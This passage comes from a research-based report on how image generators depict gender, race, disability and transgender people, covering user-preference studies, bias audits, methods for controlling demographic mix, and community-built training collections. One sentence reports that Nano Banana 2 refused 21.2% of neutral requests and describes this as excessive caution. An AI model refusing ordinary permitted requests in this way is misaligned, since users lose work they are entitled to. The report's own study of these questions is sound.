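Participants first answered 15 questions about proportions in the United States. Six were about the gender of CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners, thieves and terrorists. The other nine covered unrelated topics, such as how many people in ten suffer from depression, to hide the purpose of the study. The researchers then randomly assigned about 120 people to each of the six categories. Each participant saw 11 AI-generated pictures of ten people from their assigned category, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and indicated which mix they found appropriate. Half saw the pictures in ascending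 order of the number of women, and half in descending order.

The next table gives the results as percentages of participants in each category. "Kindergartner" usually means a child in American English, but participants thought 79% were women, so they probably took it to mean a teacher. The rows don't add up to 100 because a few people believed a category was evenly split or were wrong about which gender was in the majority.

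| Category | Believed share of men | Chose the mix they believed real | Chose equal numbers | Put the usual minority in the majority | Chose a more balanced mix, same majority | Chose a less balanced mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 80 | 18 | 5 | 16 | 43 | 12 |
| Firefighter | 82 | 32 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 37 |
| Nurse | 24 | 26 | 9 | 12 | 29 | 18 |
| Kindergartner | 21 | 30 | 3 | 8 | 21 | 33 |
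| Terrorist | 85 | 24 | 3 | 13 | 23 | 32 |
| Thief | 73 | 26 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 31 |

Across all six categories, people asked for exactly the mix they believed to be real in 26% of responses. They asked for equal numbers in only 5% and over-representation in 12%. In another 14%, they wanted only the typical gender, such as ten male firefighters, even though they knew that some firefighters are women. Richter and colleagues suggest that these participants wanted a recognisable example more than an accurate sample.

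The researchers conclude that users want pictures to reflect reality as they perceive it. Of all responses, 26% matched the participant's own estimate and about a third missed it by one person in ten, so roughly 59% were within one person of it. The researchers treat 26% as a minimum because some participants may have forgotten their earlier estimate, which was one of 15.

Forgetting can't explain the answers about CEOs, though. Random slips would go in both directions, but 64% of participants asked about CEOs chose fewer men than they believed there were, and only 12% chose more. On average, they thought that 80% of CEOs were men and wanted about 66% in the pictures. The averages for nurses also shifted towards balance, as did those for terrorists, by a smaller amount. The averages for firefighters, kindergartners and thieves didn't differ significantly from the believed proportions. For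 CEOs, people seem to have wanted pictures that resembled reality but were somewhat more equal.

Women and men answered similarly. Both moved the gender split for CEOs 14 percentage points towards balance. For nurses, women moved it 12 points and men 9. People with high and low scores on a scale of sexist attitudes also gave similar answers. Being under-represented in a job therefore didn't lead women as a whole to favour equal numbers in pictures of it.

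Support for over-representation may be even lower than 12%. For CEOs, 16% of participants put the usual minority in the majority, and for terrorists, 13% did. It is hard to believe that 13% wanted affirmative action for female terrorists, so some of these participants were probably careless or misread the task.

A developer can't simply copy these preferences, because they follow beliefs that can be wrong. Participants estimated that 80% of CEOs are men, which fell between the two official-looking figures of 90% and 69%. The mix they considered appropriate happened to be close to the labour statistics for all chief executives. Pictures may also influence what people believe. If so, a generator that matched those beliefs would help preserve any errors in them, a feedback loop that Richter and colleagues think needs research.

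The study tested only gender, sorted into women and men, so it can't show what Americans think about race, which was the issue in the Gemini episode, or about disability. It also used pictures of ten people, and someone who is happy with two women in a group of ten CEOs might still want the single CEO on a presentation slide to be a woman half the time, or never. Richter and colleagues warn that users' preferences don't settle what is right. They think a developer may put an ideal ahead of what users expect, but should say so openly. A developer could also avoid choosing for everyone by letting users set the proportions, as in *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025).

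### What generators drew in 2026

Recent audits suggest that most generators still follow habit, and that the results match none of the other three standards. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, four generations of Stable Diffusion drew men in 76.4% of 8,000 pictures covering 20 occupations. Men made up 57.6% even in the ten occupations that American women have historically dominated. Women are 82% of social workers in the United States but only 22% of those that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew. To match the real workforce, a developer would have to add women to nearly every occupation tested.

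Newer versions didn't improve steadily. The share of men rose from 77.0% in version 1.5 to 81.0% in SDXL, then fell to 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. All four models are old now, but people can still download and use them.

In more recent results for Midjourney, *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* reports 82.1% men when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7% when it described the role. Each occupation had only one picture per style of prompt, so the results are weak evidence about any particular job. But a 16-point difference from wording alone is another sign that nobody chose how often men appear.

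*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on a wider range of stereotypes. The researchers took stereotypes from two existing collections, wrote a neutral scene for each, and kept the 1,831 of 4,705 scenes in which the open model Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how stereotyped the pictures were, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 on these scenes and Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. For a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony, all four models tested drew a white couple.

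These scores describe hard cases rather than ordinary use, because the researchers left out the scenes where Qwen-Image showed no bias. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the neutral requests, mostly those about race, religion and profession, so Google's problem with excessive caution may not have ended in 2024.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether users can get around a default by asking for what they want. When Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in all three of its neutral pictures of a scene, it followed a request for the stereotype 97% of the time. It followed a request for the opposite only 54% of the time, and 31% of those pictures still showed the stereotype. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every picture the researchers sampled. Stable Diffusion 3 had a similar gap. This seriously weakens the argument that defaults don't matter because users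 can always specify, since the generator is least likely to follow requests that go against the default, and the users making those requests are the ones who most need to specify.

The researchers then tried to weaken the defaults by rewriting the prompt or by adjusting the numbers that represent it inside the model. When they supplied the stereotype that the scene evoked, a combined score for bias and accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. When software looked up the stereotype instead, the score rose by at most 2.9 points. A developer can easily write a rule for "a CEO", but users also type thousands of prompts whose stereotypes nobody has listed.

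### Identities that a default can't easily cover

Nearly all of this work is about gender and race, which viewers think they can see. Dai and colleagues could barely measure sexual orientation, because their main automated judge couldn't assign 91% of the relevant neutral pictures to either category. Transgender people don't share a single look either, so a generator might already draw some without anyone being able to count them. A default can't reliably include people whom viewers wouldn't recognise unless it adds a pin or some other symbol, which brings the problems that respondents to the 2023 survey raised.

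The standards also do little for small groups. If one CEO in a hundred belonged to some group, a generator that matched reality would need to make 69 pictures of a CEO to have an even chance of showing a member of that group. Equal numbers would make the group far more visible, but the developer would first have to decide which groups to count and would soon have more groups than people in the picture.

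A prompt that names a broad identity still leaves most of its details unspecified. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared pictures of "a person with a disability" with pictures of people who were blind, deaf or had a mobility impairment. The general prompt gave results most like those for mobility impairment, and this tendency was stronger in SDXL than in DALL·E 3. If a developer set a generator to make one CEO in ten disabled, those CEOs would probably be mostly wheelchair users.

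Developers may not think to set some attributes. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, audited 27 generators with prompts that never mentioned looks. In a sample that 550 Americans rated, the faces from all 23 generators with enough pictures to compare were more attractive than photographs of real people. Generators also have defaults for objects. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) found that when a prompt doesn't mention people, the cars and other objects in the pictures look most like the ones generators draw for prompts that mention people who are middle-aged, white or male.

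Generators that make people beautiful by default can affect people who never appear in the pictures. Alvero and colleagues asked 570 Americans to assess job applicants. Participants who had seen eight very attractive AI faces among the applicants chose 72.5% of the real candidates for an interview, while those who had seen only ordinary photographs chose 77.4% of the same candidates. The researchers had picked the AI faces for their looks, so typical output would probably have a smaller effect. Still, even a generator that balanced gender and race perfectly could make real applicants of every group look worse by comparison.

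The people in the 2023 survey may care more about how well image generators depict people like them than about how often they do. Developers often vary who appears by default by adding identity terms to the prompt. If the model draws a caricature when a user types "transgender", it will also draw one when ChatGPT adds the word, so users who never asked for a picture of a transgender person will see the caricature too.

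## The case for following and customising the identity a user specifies

When a prompt doesn't specify an identity, the image generator's default is a guess about whom the user wants to see. A user who types "a transgender woman at a corporate event" removes most of that guesswork, and can usually judge better than the developer whether the picture is right. On this view, the system should use every word of the prompt and let the user correct the result.

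Letting users decide also means developers don't have to settle some questions that have no general answer. Interviewees in Ungless and colleagues' study worried about pictures that wrongly mixed masculine and feminine features, but some transgender people have that mix and would like to see it. A single rule about features such as beards would fail one group or the other, while users making their own pictures can say which features they want.

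### Why "no change" divided respondents

The simplest version of this design is a generator that uses the whole prompt and does nothing else. In the 2023 survey, this was the proposal to leave the models unchanged, which respondents rated 3.5 out of 7. Their comments were mainly about stereotyping.

Some respondents still considered it their preferred outcome. The paper doesn't record why, but they may have expected the models to improve without special rules or thought the quick fixes were worse. Unlike the quick fixes, it didn't change what the user had asked for or add a comment.

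The proposal to train on additional images would treat the prompt the same way as "no change", but the model would learn to draw non-cisgender people better. It scored 1.8 points higher. Respondents who complained about "no change" therefore seem to have objected to the pictures, not to the principle of doing what the user asks.

### Changing the picture afterwards

A generator that only follows the prompt doesn't help the user when the picture is wrong. Some respondents proposed customisation, which would then let the user adjust the pictured person's gender presentation (how looks and clothes signal gender) or add a pin or other symbol. Unlike the survey's symbol proposal, customisation would let the user decide whether to have a symbol. One respondent had already named the lack of such control as a possible harm of the models.

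Ungless and colleagues think customisation could partly make up for training data that lacks variety. A model may not have learned anything useful about what "agender" means, but an agender user could start from an ordinary portrait and change the hair, clothes and face shape until it looked right. The model would only need to be able to make each change. When the paper appeared, OpenAI had recently introduced a tool for extending a picture beyond its edges. OpenAI's current tools let users correct images through conversation, which is much closer to what respondents described.

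The interviewees hoped for more than accuracy. One imagined "gender affirmative" pictures, and another imagined a persona "perfectly aligned with what you want". For someone whose body doesn't match their sense of who they are, a generated picture could show them as they see themselves, which a photograph can't. Only that person can judge whether the picture is right, so this may be the best argument for giving users control.

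Giving each user control still does not give the community a say in how it is depicted. One interviewee feared that models would soon make images "of people out of nothing without involving the people". A cisgender advertiser with excellent controls could make images of non-cisgender people without involving any of them.

### Letting the user choose the mix

A user who wants a set of pictures may care about the mix of people more than about any one of them. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose that mix, a method they call target-based prompting. Suppose someone wants 12 pictures of a doctor:

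1. The user picks a target, such as equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, or the racial make-up of American doctors.
2. If the target depends on statistics, a language model supplies the proportions, along with its sources and a confidence score. When it finds no reliable figures, as for "a happy person", the system uses equal shares of six skin types unless the user sets something else.
3. The system writes a prompt for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin", and divides the pictures between the prompts. For equal thirds, each prompt gets four.
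4. Software estimates the skin tone of each face and compares the result with the target.

The comparison uses an error score, the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² over all groups, where pᵢ is the actual share of group i and qᵢ is its target share. A perfect match scores 0. If the target is equal shares for three skin-tone groups, a set of images in which everyone has light skin scores 0.67.

Nizam and Davis tested the method on headshots for 30 occupations and six other descriptions, such as "a friendly person". The table gives the errors for the occupations on their main model, a version of Stable Diffusion, when the target was equal shares. EntiGen, ITI-GEN and Fair Diffusion are earlier methods for varying who appears in the images.

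| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 |
| Target-based prompting | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 |

Target-based prompting cut the average error by 76.7% on this model and by 69% to 91% on three others. For high-status jobs, the share of people with the two darkest skin types rose from under 2% to 30%, which leaves little doubt that the method worked. The exact error scores are less certain, because the skin-tone shares reported for those jobs imply a starting error of at least 0.22 by the paper's own formula, not the reported 0.179.

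Two of the older methods made the mix of people worse than no intervention did. EntiGen, which adds ready-made identity phrases to the prompt, produced between 77% and 93% dark-skinned people when the target was a third. Nizam and Davis explain that captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so adding "dark skin" to a prompt changes the image a lot, while adding "light skin" hardly changes it. Captions similarly leave out "cisgender". How much control users get when they specify an identity therefore depends on what caption writers thought worth mentioning.

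The method controls how many people of each group appear, but not how the model draws them. As a stress test, the researchers asked for 50 people in high-status jobs, 80% of them Black. Software that classifies skin tone put 43 of the 50 in the darkest of its six skin types and none in the next two. Lighting can distort the software's results, but the model probably gave nearly every Black person the darkest tone on the scale. A user would have received the number of Black people they requested, but not the range of complexions that Black people have.

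Software made all the measurements, and the researchers chose the targets. The study provides no evidence on whether users would want to set a target, which ones they would choose, or what people from the depicted groups would think of the pictures.

### Setting several targets at once

Changing one attribute can skew another. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) used ITI-GEN to balance eight attributes, one at a time, in pictures for 26 occupations. Other attributes became more skewed in over 29% of cases. In another test, varying the ethnicity of athletes made the gender balance worse, because the South Asian athletes were mostly men.

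Their system, InterMit, takes these side effects into account. The user picks the attributes to balance, a target mix for each, and weights for how much each one matters. The system generates 48 pictures for the original prompt and 48 for each variation, such as "a photo of a female musician". A second model then answers multiple-choice questions about every picture, including the person's gender. InterMit uses the answers to calculate how far each attribute is from the user's target, on a scale from 0 to 1, and to estimate how balancing one attribute would affect the others. It rewrites the prompt to balance the attribute with the largest estimated weighted improvement, and repeats this until the weighted total of the distances falls below 0.35.

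The next table works through an invented case in which the user gives gender a weight of 0.7 and age a weight of 0.3.

| | Gender bias | Age bias | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| If the system balances gender | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| If the system balances age | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.56 |

The system would balance gender and stop, because 0.25 is below the threshold, even though the ages would be more skewed than before. If the user changed the weights to 0.4 for gender and 0.6 for age, it would balance age instead and stop at a total of 0.32, with gender as skewed as before. InterMit can alert users to these trade-offs, which matters because a total below the threshold can hide a large remaining bias.

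On Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early model, InterMit left an average bias of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN, by balancing an average of 2.38 of the 3.15 attributes requested. The 0.33 partly reflects InterMit's stopping rule, since the system stops as soon as bias falls below 0.35.

Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on the target. Shukla and colleagues first aimed for equal shares of different kinds of clothing in pictures of computer programmers. They then replaced that target with the mix in 48 photographs of real programmers, who mostly dressed informally. For one model, the estimated benefit of varying the clothes fell from +0.88 to −0.79, meaning that the change now created a bias instead of fixing one.

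No human judged InterMit's pictures in the reported tests. The system's published question about gender offers only "male" and "female", so a non-binary user would have to change the system's questions to set a target for people like themselves.

*FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) tested a related system, in which a language model lists the attributes that a prompt leaves open, picks values at random from a chosen distribution, and adds them to the prompt. Twenty evaluators scored sets of nine pictures on a 5-point scale. With equal shares as the target and GPT-4o as the language model, the diversity score for pictures of occupations rose from 2.79 to 3.92, while the score for matching the prompt fell from 4.08 to 3.79.

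That drop is a modest loss of usability, but the loss can be much larger for a single prompt. When the prompt was "inspiration", the language model listed gender, race and age among the things to vary, and the resulting pictures no longer reflected the word. The paper doesn't describe the evaluators' identities, so the scores can't be taken as the views of the people depicted.

### The work of correcting a stereotype

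Most people who want a particular person in a picture don't have a system like InterMit, so they rewrite the prompt and try again. In *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, de Groote and Riccio watched ten artists and other creative workers do this with Stable Diffusion 3. Each participant chose a person or scene they expected the model to get wrong, described the ideal picture, and then tried up to ten times to produce it while thinking aloud. The website they used made a new picture for every prompt, so they could not keep one that was nearly right and fix a detail.

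| What the artist wanted | The problem | What happened after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| A female AI researcher | A polished young white woman who seemed to be posing for an advertisement | With "Japanese" added, it was dark outside the office, which the artist linked to a stereotype about overwork |
| A tired café owner in Turin | The "blonde" owner often smiled and posed | The "Gambian" and "Latin American" owners were unsmiling and focused on their work |
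| A realistic Japanese girl in a kimono | Anime-style pictures | Describing the costume without the word "kimono" gave a realistic girl, but she looked Chinese or Vietnamese to the artist |
| A gay man | Nakedness and muscles | Asking for other body types brought more nudity, and the artist finally got a clothed man by placing him in the mountains in winter |

De Groote and Riccio call the new stereotypes "secondary biases". *Fair Generation Without Unfair Distortions* describes a similar problem that engineers call attribute entanglement, in which changing one attribute unintentionally alters others. A word such as "Japanese" can bring in whatever tended to appear with it in the training images. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that they didn't check whether their group prompts also changed people's clothes, expressions or surroundings. A set of images of doctors could have balanced skin tones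 and still show the light-skinned doctors in better offices.

A dark window in one picture could be chance, and the artists were looking for stereotypes because the researchers had asked them to. The café comparison is more convincing because the artist varied the description of the owner within the same scene, and it fits the side effects that Shukla and colleagues measured across many pictures. Still, ten people using one model on one website can't show how often secondary biases occur.

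Telling the generator to leave something out often failed as well. The artist who wanted an AI researcher tried "No glasses", "No white person" and "No pretty face", but all three kept appearing. One likely reason is that naming a thing steers the model towards it, even after the word "no". She compared the process to "correcting a kid". Another artist, a film-maker, never named the Islamic religious figure he had in mind because he feared a caricature, so the problem limited what he asked for before he had made any pictures.

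All users are free to specify an identity, but this work falls mostly on people whose requests differ from the default. The audit of Flux by Vonderhaar and colleagues, described earlier, allows a rough estimate of how much. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, a user needs 1/s attempts on average. Someone who wanted a couple of a man and a woman would need about one attempt. Someone who typed "lesbian" would need 1.3 to get two women, and someone who typed "non-binary" would need about 26 to get even one person who looked non-binary.

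Newer tools should reduce some of this work, because a user can keep a picture and ask the tool to remove only the glasses. The artists' study can't show whether such edits also introduce secondary biases. It reports the artists' gender and nationality but not their sexuality or ethnicity, so it is unclear how many were trying to depict people like themselves.

### Misuse of fine control

Ungless and colleagues acknowledge that people could also use customisation to make more harmful images. A user who can remove a beard from a picture of a transgender woman can also add one to mock her. Some transgender women have beards and want pictures that show them, so the wording of a request to add a beard may not reveal whether the user intends mockery. A filter that blocked these requests would also stop the women who want accurate pictures of themselves.

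Control over the image matters more to abusers as models improve. In 2022, anyone could get a caricature of a transgender person by typing the word "transgender". When a model produces pictures of ordinary people by default, someone who wants a demeaning picture has to ask for it, and the result may be realistic enough to pass for a photograph. Survey respondents already feared transphobic propaganda when the pictures were much cruder.

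A developer could reduce the worst risk by allowing detailed changes to invented people but not to photographs of real ones. Altering a real transgender person's gender presentation without consent is an attack on that person, much like removing a Muslim woman's headscarf. But the affirming pictures of themselves that interviewees hoped for would often start with a photograph, so the same rule would block one of the best uses of the tool. Asking for proof that the photograph shows the user would help, but it would require people to identify themselves to a company.

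Nizam and Davis warn that people could use targets to exclude a group. A landlord could set the share of Black tenants in a series of advertisements to zero. The added danger seems small, because the landlord could already type "white tenants" into an ordinary generator. Their system also saves the target and every rewritten prompt. These records would give an investigator better evidence than most generators do, if the company running the system keeps them and hands them over.

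### What control can't supply

Users can get around some gaps in what a model can depict by describing the individual details they want. One interviewee feared that generators would dress Indigenous non-cisgender people in religious clothing instead of showing them as ordinary people. The 2023 audit found that models typically showed two-spirit people in an approximation of traditional dress and often drew two figures. A user could ask for "one person in a grey suit" and probably get it, because the model can already draw suits.

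This stops working when the missing part is essential. One artist wanted an image of Chinese men placing small cups of baijiu, a Chinese liquor, in front of a tombstone. The artist struggled to get the model to draw the cups as offerings, and the model gave the men Western hairstyles even though the prompts were in Chinese. The participant in Mack and colleagues' study had the same trouble getting an image of a blind woman pouring a drink, however precisely she described it.

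Knowing the subject well doesn't solve the problem either. Tian and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation in which people with disabilities, health conditions and accessibility needs helped write the prompts. The generators still disproportionately showed disabled people as elderly, sad and in wheelchairs.

Trying again helps only if the model sometimes draws what the user wants. In the Flux audit, the few people who looked non-binary were nearly all masculine-looking figures in feminine clothes. If the audit's overall figures hold for the prompt "non-binary", a user who wanted any other non-binary look would find it in about one picture in 1,100. Better controls would let that user describe the look more exactly, but they wouldn't make the model any more able to draw it.

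Ungless and colleagues call for methods that can learn to depict small communities from much less data. One possibility is to show the model examples. ITI-GEN already learns from reference photographs rather than words alone, but in Nizam and Davis's test its pictures were more skewed than those made with no fix.

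## The case for changing the training data with the communities depicted

Suppressing terms, warning users, adjusting defaults and adding controls all leave the same gap in what the model has learned. To close it, a developer has to change the pictures and captions the model learns from.

Training on additional images of non-cisgender people was the only proposal in the 2023 survey with a mean rating above neutral. But even respondents who wanted better data worried about where the images would come from, and some queer artists don't want their work used to train generators at all.

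### What respondents wanted from new training data

In their written suggestions to Ungless and colleagues, many respondents asked for more data, while others cared more about selection and wanted "a diverse and representative set of images". These requests can conflict, because much of the web material labelled "transgender" is pornography, and collecting more of it without filtering would probably make the sexualisation worse.

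Respondents also doubted that anyone could gather representative training data. Interviewees pointed out that some communities are small, and that others appear in fewer photographs for social, historical and technical reasons. One wanted generators to show how people in the global south express gender, which web pictures with English captions are unlikely to cover.

A larger collection can also repeat a stereotype. Ungless told Queer in AI that extra pictures of two-spirit people might be "just more data of very particular situations". If most of the pictures are taken at ceremonies, adding more will teach the model to associate two-spirit people with ceremonial dress. According to the same interview, respondents wondered who would own the data, especially images of Indigenous people. A photographer may hold the copyright in a picture of a ceremony even if the people in it never agreed to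 let a company use it.

The most serious worry was safety, because a collection of photographs labelled "transgender" could help someone train software to identify transgender people. Respondents had mentioned this use when describing possible harms. Because of this risk, Ungless and colleagues share the images from their own audit only on request, even though the people in them don't exist.

Leaving out the labels would remove much of the danger, but also much of the benefit. Suppose a photograph of a transgender woman at work is captioned "a woman at work". The model may become more likely to draw someone like her when a user asks for a woman, but it learns nothing about the word "transgender". To improve how the model responds to an identity term, someone has to label pictures of people with that term.

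Partly for these reasons, respondents and interviewees wanted a say in the process. One interviewee asked for community input "at every step". Two respondents suggested using non-cisgender people's feedback in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that adjusts a model towards outputs people prefer. Ungless and colleagues recommend letting the community lead in selecting and labelling images. They also recommend diverse hiring and paid consultancy.

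In *Queering the Audits*, 16 queer participants examined four imagined AI systems, none of them an image generator, and traced harms in all four to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. The organisers acknowledge that their worksheets, which asked about every stage of development, may have steered the groups towards similar answers. Even so, people who only rate finished pictures cannot question which photographs the developer collected or what the captions called people.

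### How training data change what a model draws

The images a generator produces for a word depend on which training pictures are labeled with it and what share of the data those pictures make up.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested the effect of that share directly, using unsafe images, such as those showing violence or nudity. They trained the same image generator several times, changing only the training set. Each version produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts written to provoke unsafe content. The table shows five of the versions.

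| Size of training set | Unsafe images in it | Unsafe share of training set | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |

The same 96,000 images had a much larger effect in a training set of one million than in one of nearly eight million. On harmless prompts, every version produced about 1% unsafe images, so the training data mattered only when someone tried to get unsafe images.

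If the share also matters for pictures of a community, which the experiment didn't test, small collections would have little effect. OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images. In a set of 400 million, 400 good photographs would be one in a million. The developer would have to count each one 1,000 times to give them the influence of even 0.1% of the data.

Repeating each donated portrait 1,000 times in the training data creates a privacy risk. OpenAI found that DALL·E 2's predecessors sometimes reproduced training images almost exactly, and that those images had many near-copies in the data. Almost all of them were simple graphics, not photographs, and OpenAI no longer saw the problem in its tests after removing the near-copies. But people who donate portraits would want to know that a generator can't reproduce their faces for strangers, and the repetition makes that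 harder to assure.

A developer can instead fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on a small set of pictures. This is cheaper and gives the new pictures more influence, but it can also undo earlier safety work. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the version that had seen no unsafe images, using a small set of entirely safe photographs, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points. A developer who fine-tuned a model on a community's best photographs would therefore need to repeat the safety tests.

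The experiment also suggests that removing unsafe images from the training data has limits. Even after the researchers discarded every training image that any of four safety programs flagged, 13.6% of the output was unsafe. They suspect that the model combines things it learned separately. If so, a developer could delete all the pornography labelled "transgender" and the model might still produce some by combining what it learned about nudity with what it learned about the word.

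### Filters that remove people

OpenAI's 2022 account of DALL·E 2's training data is still one of the clearest records of a safety filter changing who a generator draws. The company wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content before training. It set its filters to catch nearly all such images, even if they also removed acceptable ones, because a developer can train a model on more data later but can't easily remove what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those images broke no rule.

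To check the filters' effect, OpenAI trained one copy of an earlier generator, GLIDE, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew men almost exclusively. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that sexualised pictures of women in the data and bias in the filters had both contributed to this imbalance.

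The change in the captions looks small. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48% of the total. The change in the pictures of CEOs sounds much larger, although OpenAI gave no counts for them. An overall word count may therefore miss a larger change in particular kinds of scene.

OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight. It trained another program to estimate whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered data. If the program estimated an 80% chance that an image came from the unfiltered data, images like it were four times as common before filtering (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so each one left would count four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values.

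The same idea could in principle help a group whose web images are often pornographic. In an invented example, a dataset has 100,000 images captioned "transgender", half of them pornographic. A filter removes all 50,000 pornographic images and, by mistake, 10,000 ordinary ones. The remaining 40,000 portray transgender people far better, but the word now appears 60% less often. Counting each remaining image 2.5 times would restore the word's original frequency without bringing back the pornography.

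The correction works only if the program detects that the group has shrunk. OpenAI kept its program simple so that it would pick up broad categories, and it could easily miss a small community. The company's example caption words were "parent", "woman" and "kid". A developer would have to check "transgender" or "two-spirit" separately.

Quality filters can also remove people from training data. Many developers use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches its caption, and keep only the pairs with the highest scores. This method produced the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied it to 12.8 million pairs from a similar collection and kept the top 30%. The filter removed pairs with words such as "transgender", "gay" and "lesbian" in their captions much more often than pairs with other identity words.

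The filter also widened existing gaps. Among pictures with a single face, software counted 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Although the filter removed material about gay people, many images from pornographic websites survived both it and a separate filter for explicit content.

Hong and colleagues had to infer identity from caption words and from software's predictions about faces, and the filter may have rejected some pairs because their captions were poor. Even so, a developer who paid a community for photographs and then ran them through a standard filter could discard many of them.

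Human reviewers might keep training data that filters would remove. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that text filters flagged mentions of transgender people too often, and that people would have kept 88.5% of the content one filtering strategy flagged. The study was about language models, but image generators learn from captions, so text filters can affect them too.

### Three disability organisations build their own collections

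In *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) tried to involve communities from the beginning. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, worked for three months with one American and two Kenyan organisations. It chose blindness and dwarfism because an internal review of images from 662 prompts had found more defects in depictions of these than of other disabilities.

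| Organisation | Size | People consulted | Themes it stressed | Groups it didn't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan, for people with vision impairments | Over 3,000 learners | 16 | Education, assistive technology, work | Rural members, younger children and students |
| Kenyan, for people of short stature | Over 600 members | 57 | Ability, education, cultural diversity | Elderly members |
| American, for people with dwarfism | Over 7,500 members | 5 board members, then a meeting of 18 board members and committee chairs | Family, celebration, diversity | LGBTQ members |

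In each organisation, one project lead worked on the collection three days a week, using software called the Community Library Creator. The researchers built it during the project and changed it in response to what the leads told them. The work had five steps:

1. The lead picked about ten pictures that represented the community well and explained what made each one good.
2. The lead laid out an imaginary magazine with a cover and five feature pages, which meant choosing the most important themes.
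3. The lead consulted members and revised the themes.
4. The lead collected 400 pictures, ideally about 20 for each of 20 narrower themes. For each picture, the lead wrote down why it was a good representation and drew labelled boxes around up to five important people, animals or objects.
5. The lead rated about 300 AI-generated images from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

The researchers asked for good pictures to avoid making people dwell on insulting ones. The leads brought up stereotypes anyway, and mostly defined a good picture as one that contradicted them. The lead for the Kenyan short stature organisation chose three footballers in the middle of a game. The lead for the vision impairment organisation wanted to see a person's hands on a braille device, preferably with other people around, instead of the device alone. The American lead recropped a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism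 on a stage to include the audience, who were also members of the community. In the new version, people were enjoying a show together, and a viewer was less likely to see exploitation.

The leads also had to decide whether to show life as it is or as they would like it to be. The American lead said that people with dwarfism are used to strangers staring at them. She was open to pictures of a world without this, but thought some should still show the staring because they would be true to life.

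At a workshop in Nairobi, blind people from the city feared that pictures of blind people in the countryside would reinforce stereotypes, but they also saw that leaving those pictures out would marginalize rural people. The project lead proposed asking rural members. On visits to the countryside, he unexpectedly met many blind farmers and added farming as a theme.

Collecting the same number of pictures for every theme proved hard. The library for blind people had only seven pictures of work in the digital economy and 13 of farming. The American lead estimated that there are about 400 types of dwarfism, so 400 pictures would allow one of each. The Kenyan short stature organisation wanted its pictures to reflect 42 tribes. Developers like balanced data because an overrepresented theme can dominate what a model learns, but a theme such as work needs more pictures than graduation.

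The ratings drew on knowledge that most outsiders lack. One generated image showed a teacher of short stature at a blackboard. The Kenyan lead thought the teacher looked like a child in uniform and noticed that her stool was unsafe. The stools people use fold up and have a second step, which makes them harder to fall off.

Thieme and colleagues did not retrain any model in this study. The rated images came from three existing generators (GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 Ultra and a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5), and the researchers leave it to future work to show how the collections could improve one. The organisations said they were very satisfied with how the libraries represented their communities, but they were judging their own photographs. The researchers also removed clearly offensive images before the rating task. This spared the leads some distress, but the ratings therefore can't show how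 often the generators fail in the worst ways.

### Deciding what counts as a good picture

A developer who retrained a model on such a collection would need a way to tell whether its pictures had improved. Common automatic scores are a poor guide. Thieme and colleagues cite earlier work in which authentic pictures of assistive technology scored poorly and inaccurate ones, such as braille displays that looked like paper, scored well.

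Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, asked communities to define "cultural appropriateness" before anyone measured it. They held hour-long online workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and with current and former residents of two Indian states, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Each community considered two objects that matter to it:

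- a guide cane and a braille notetaker in the UK
- the Kasavu saree and the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat, in Kerala
- the Pallanguzhi, a board game, and the Mridangam, a drum, in Tamil Nadu

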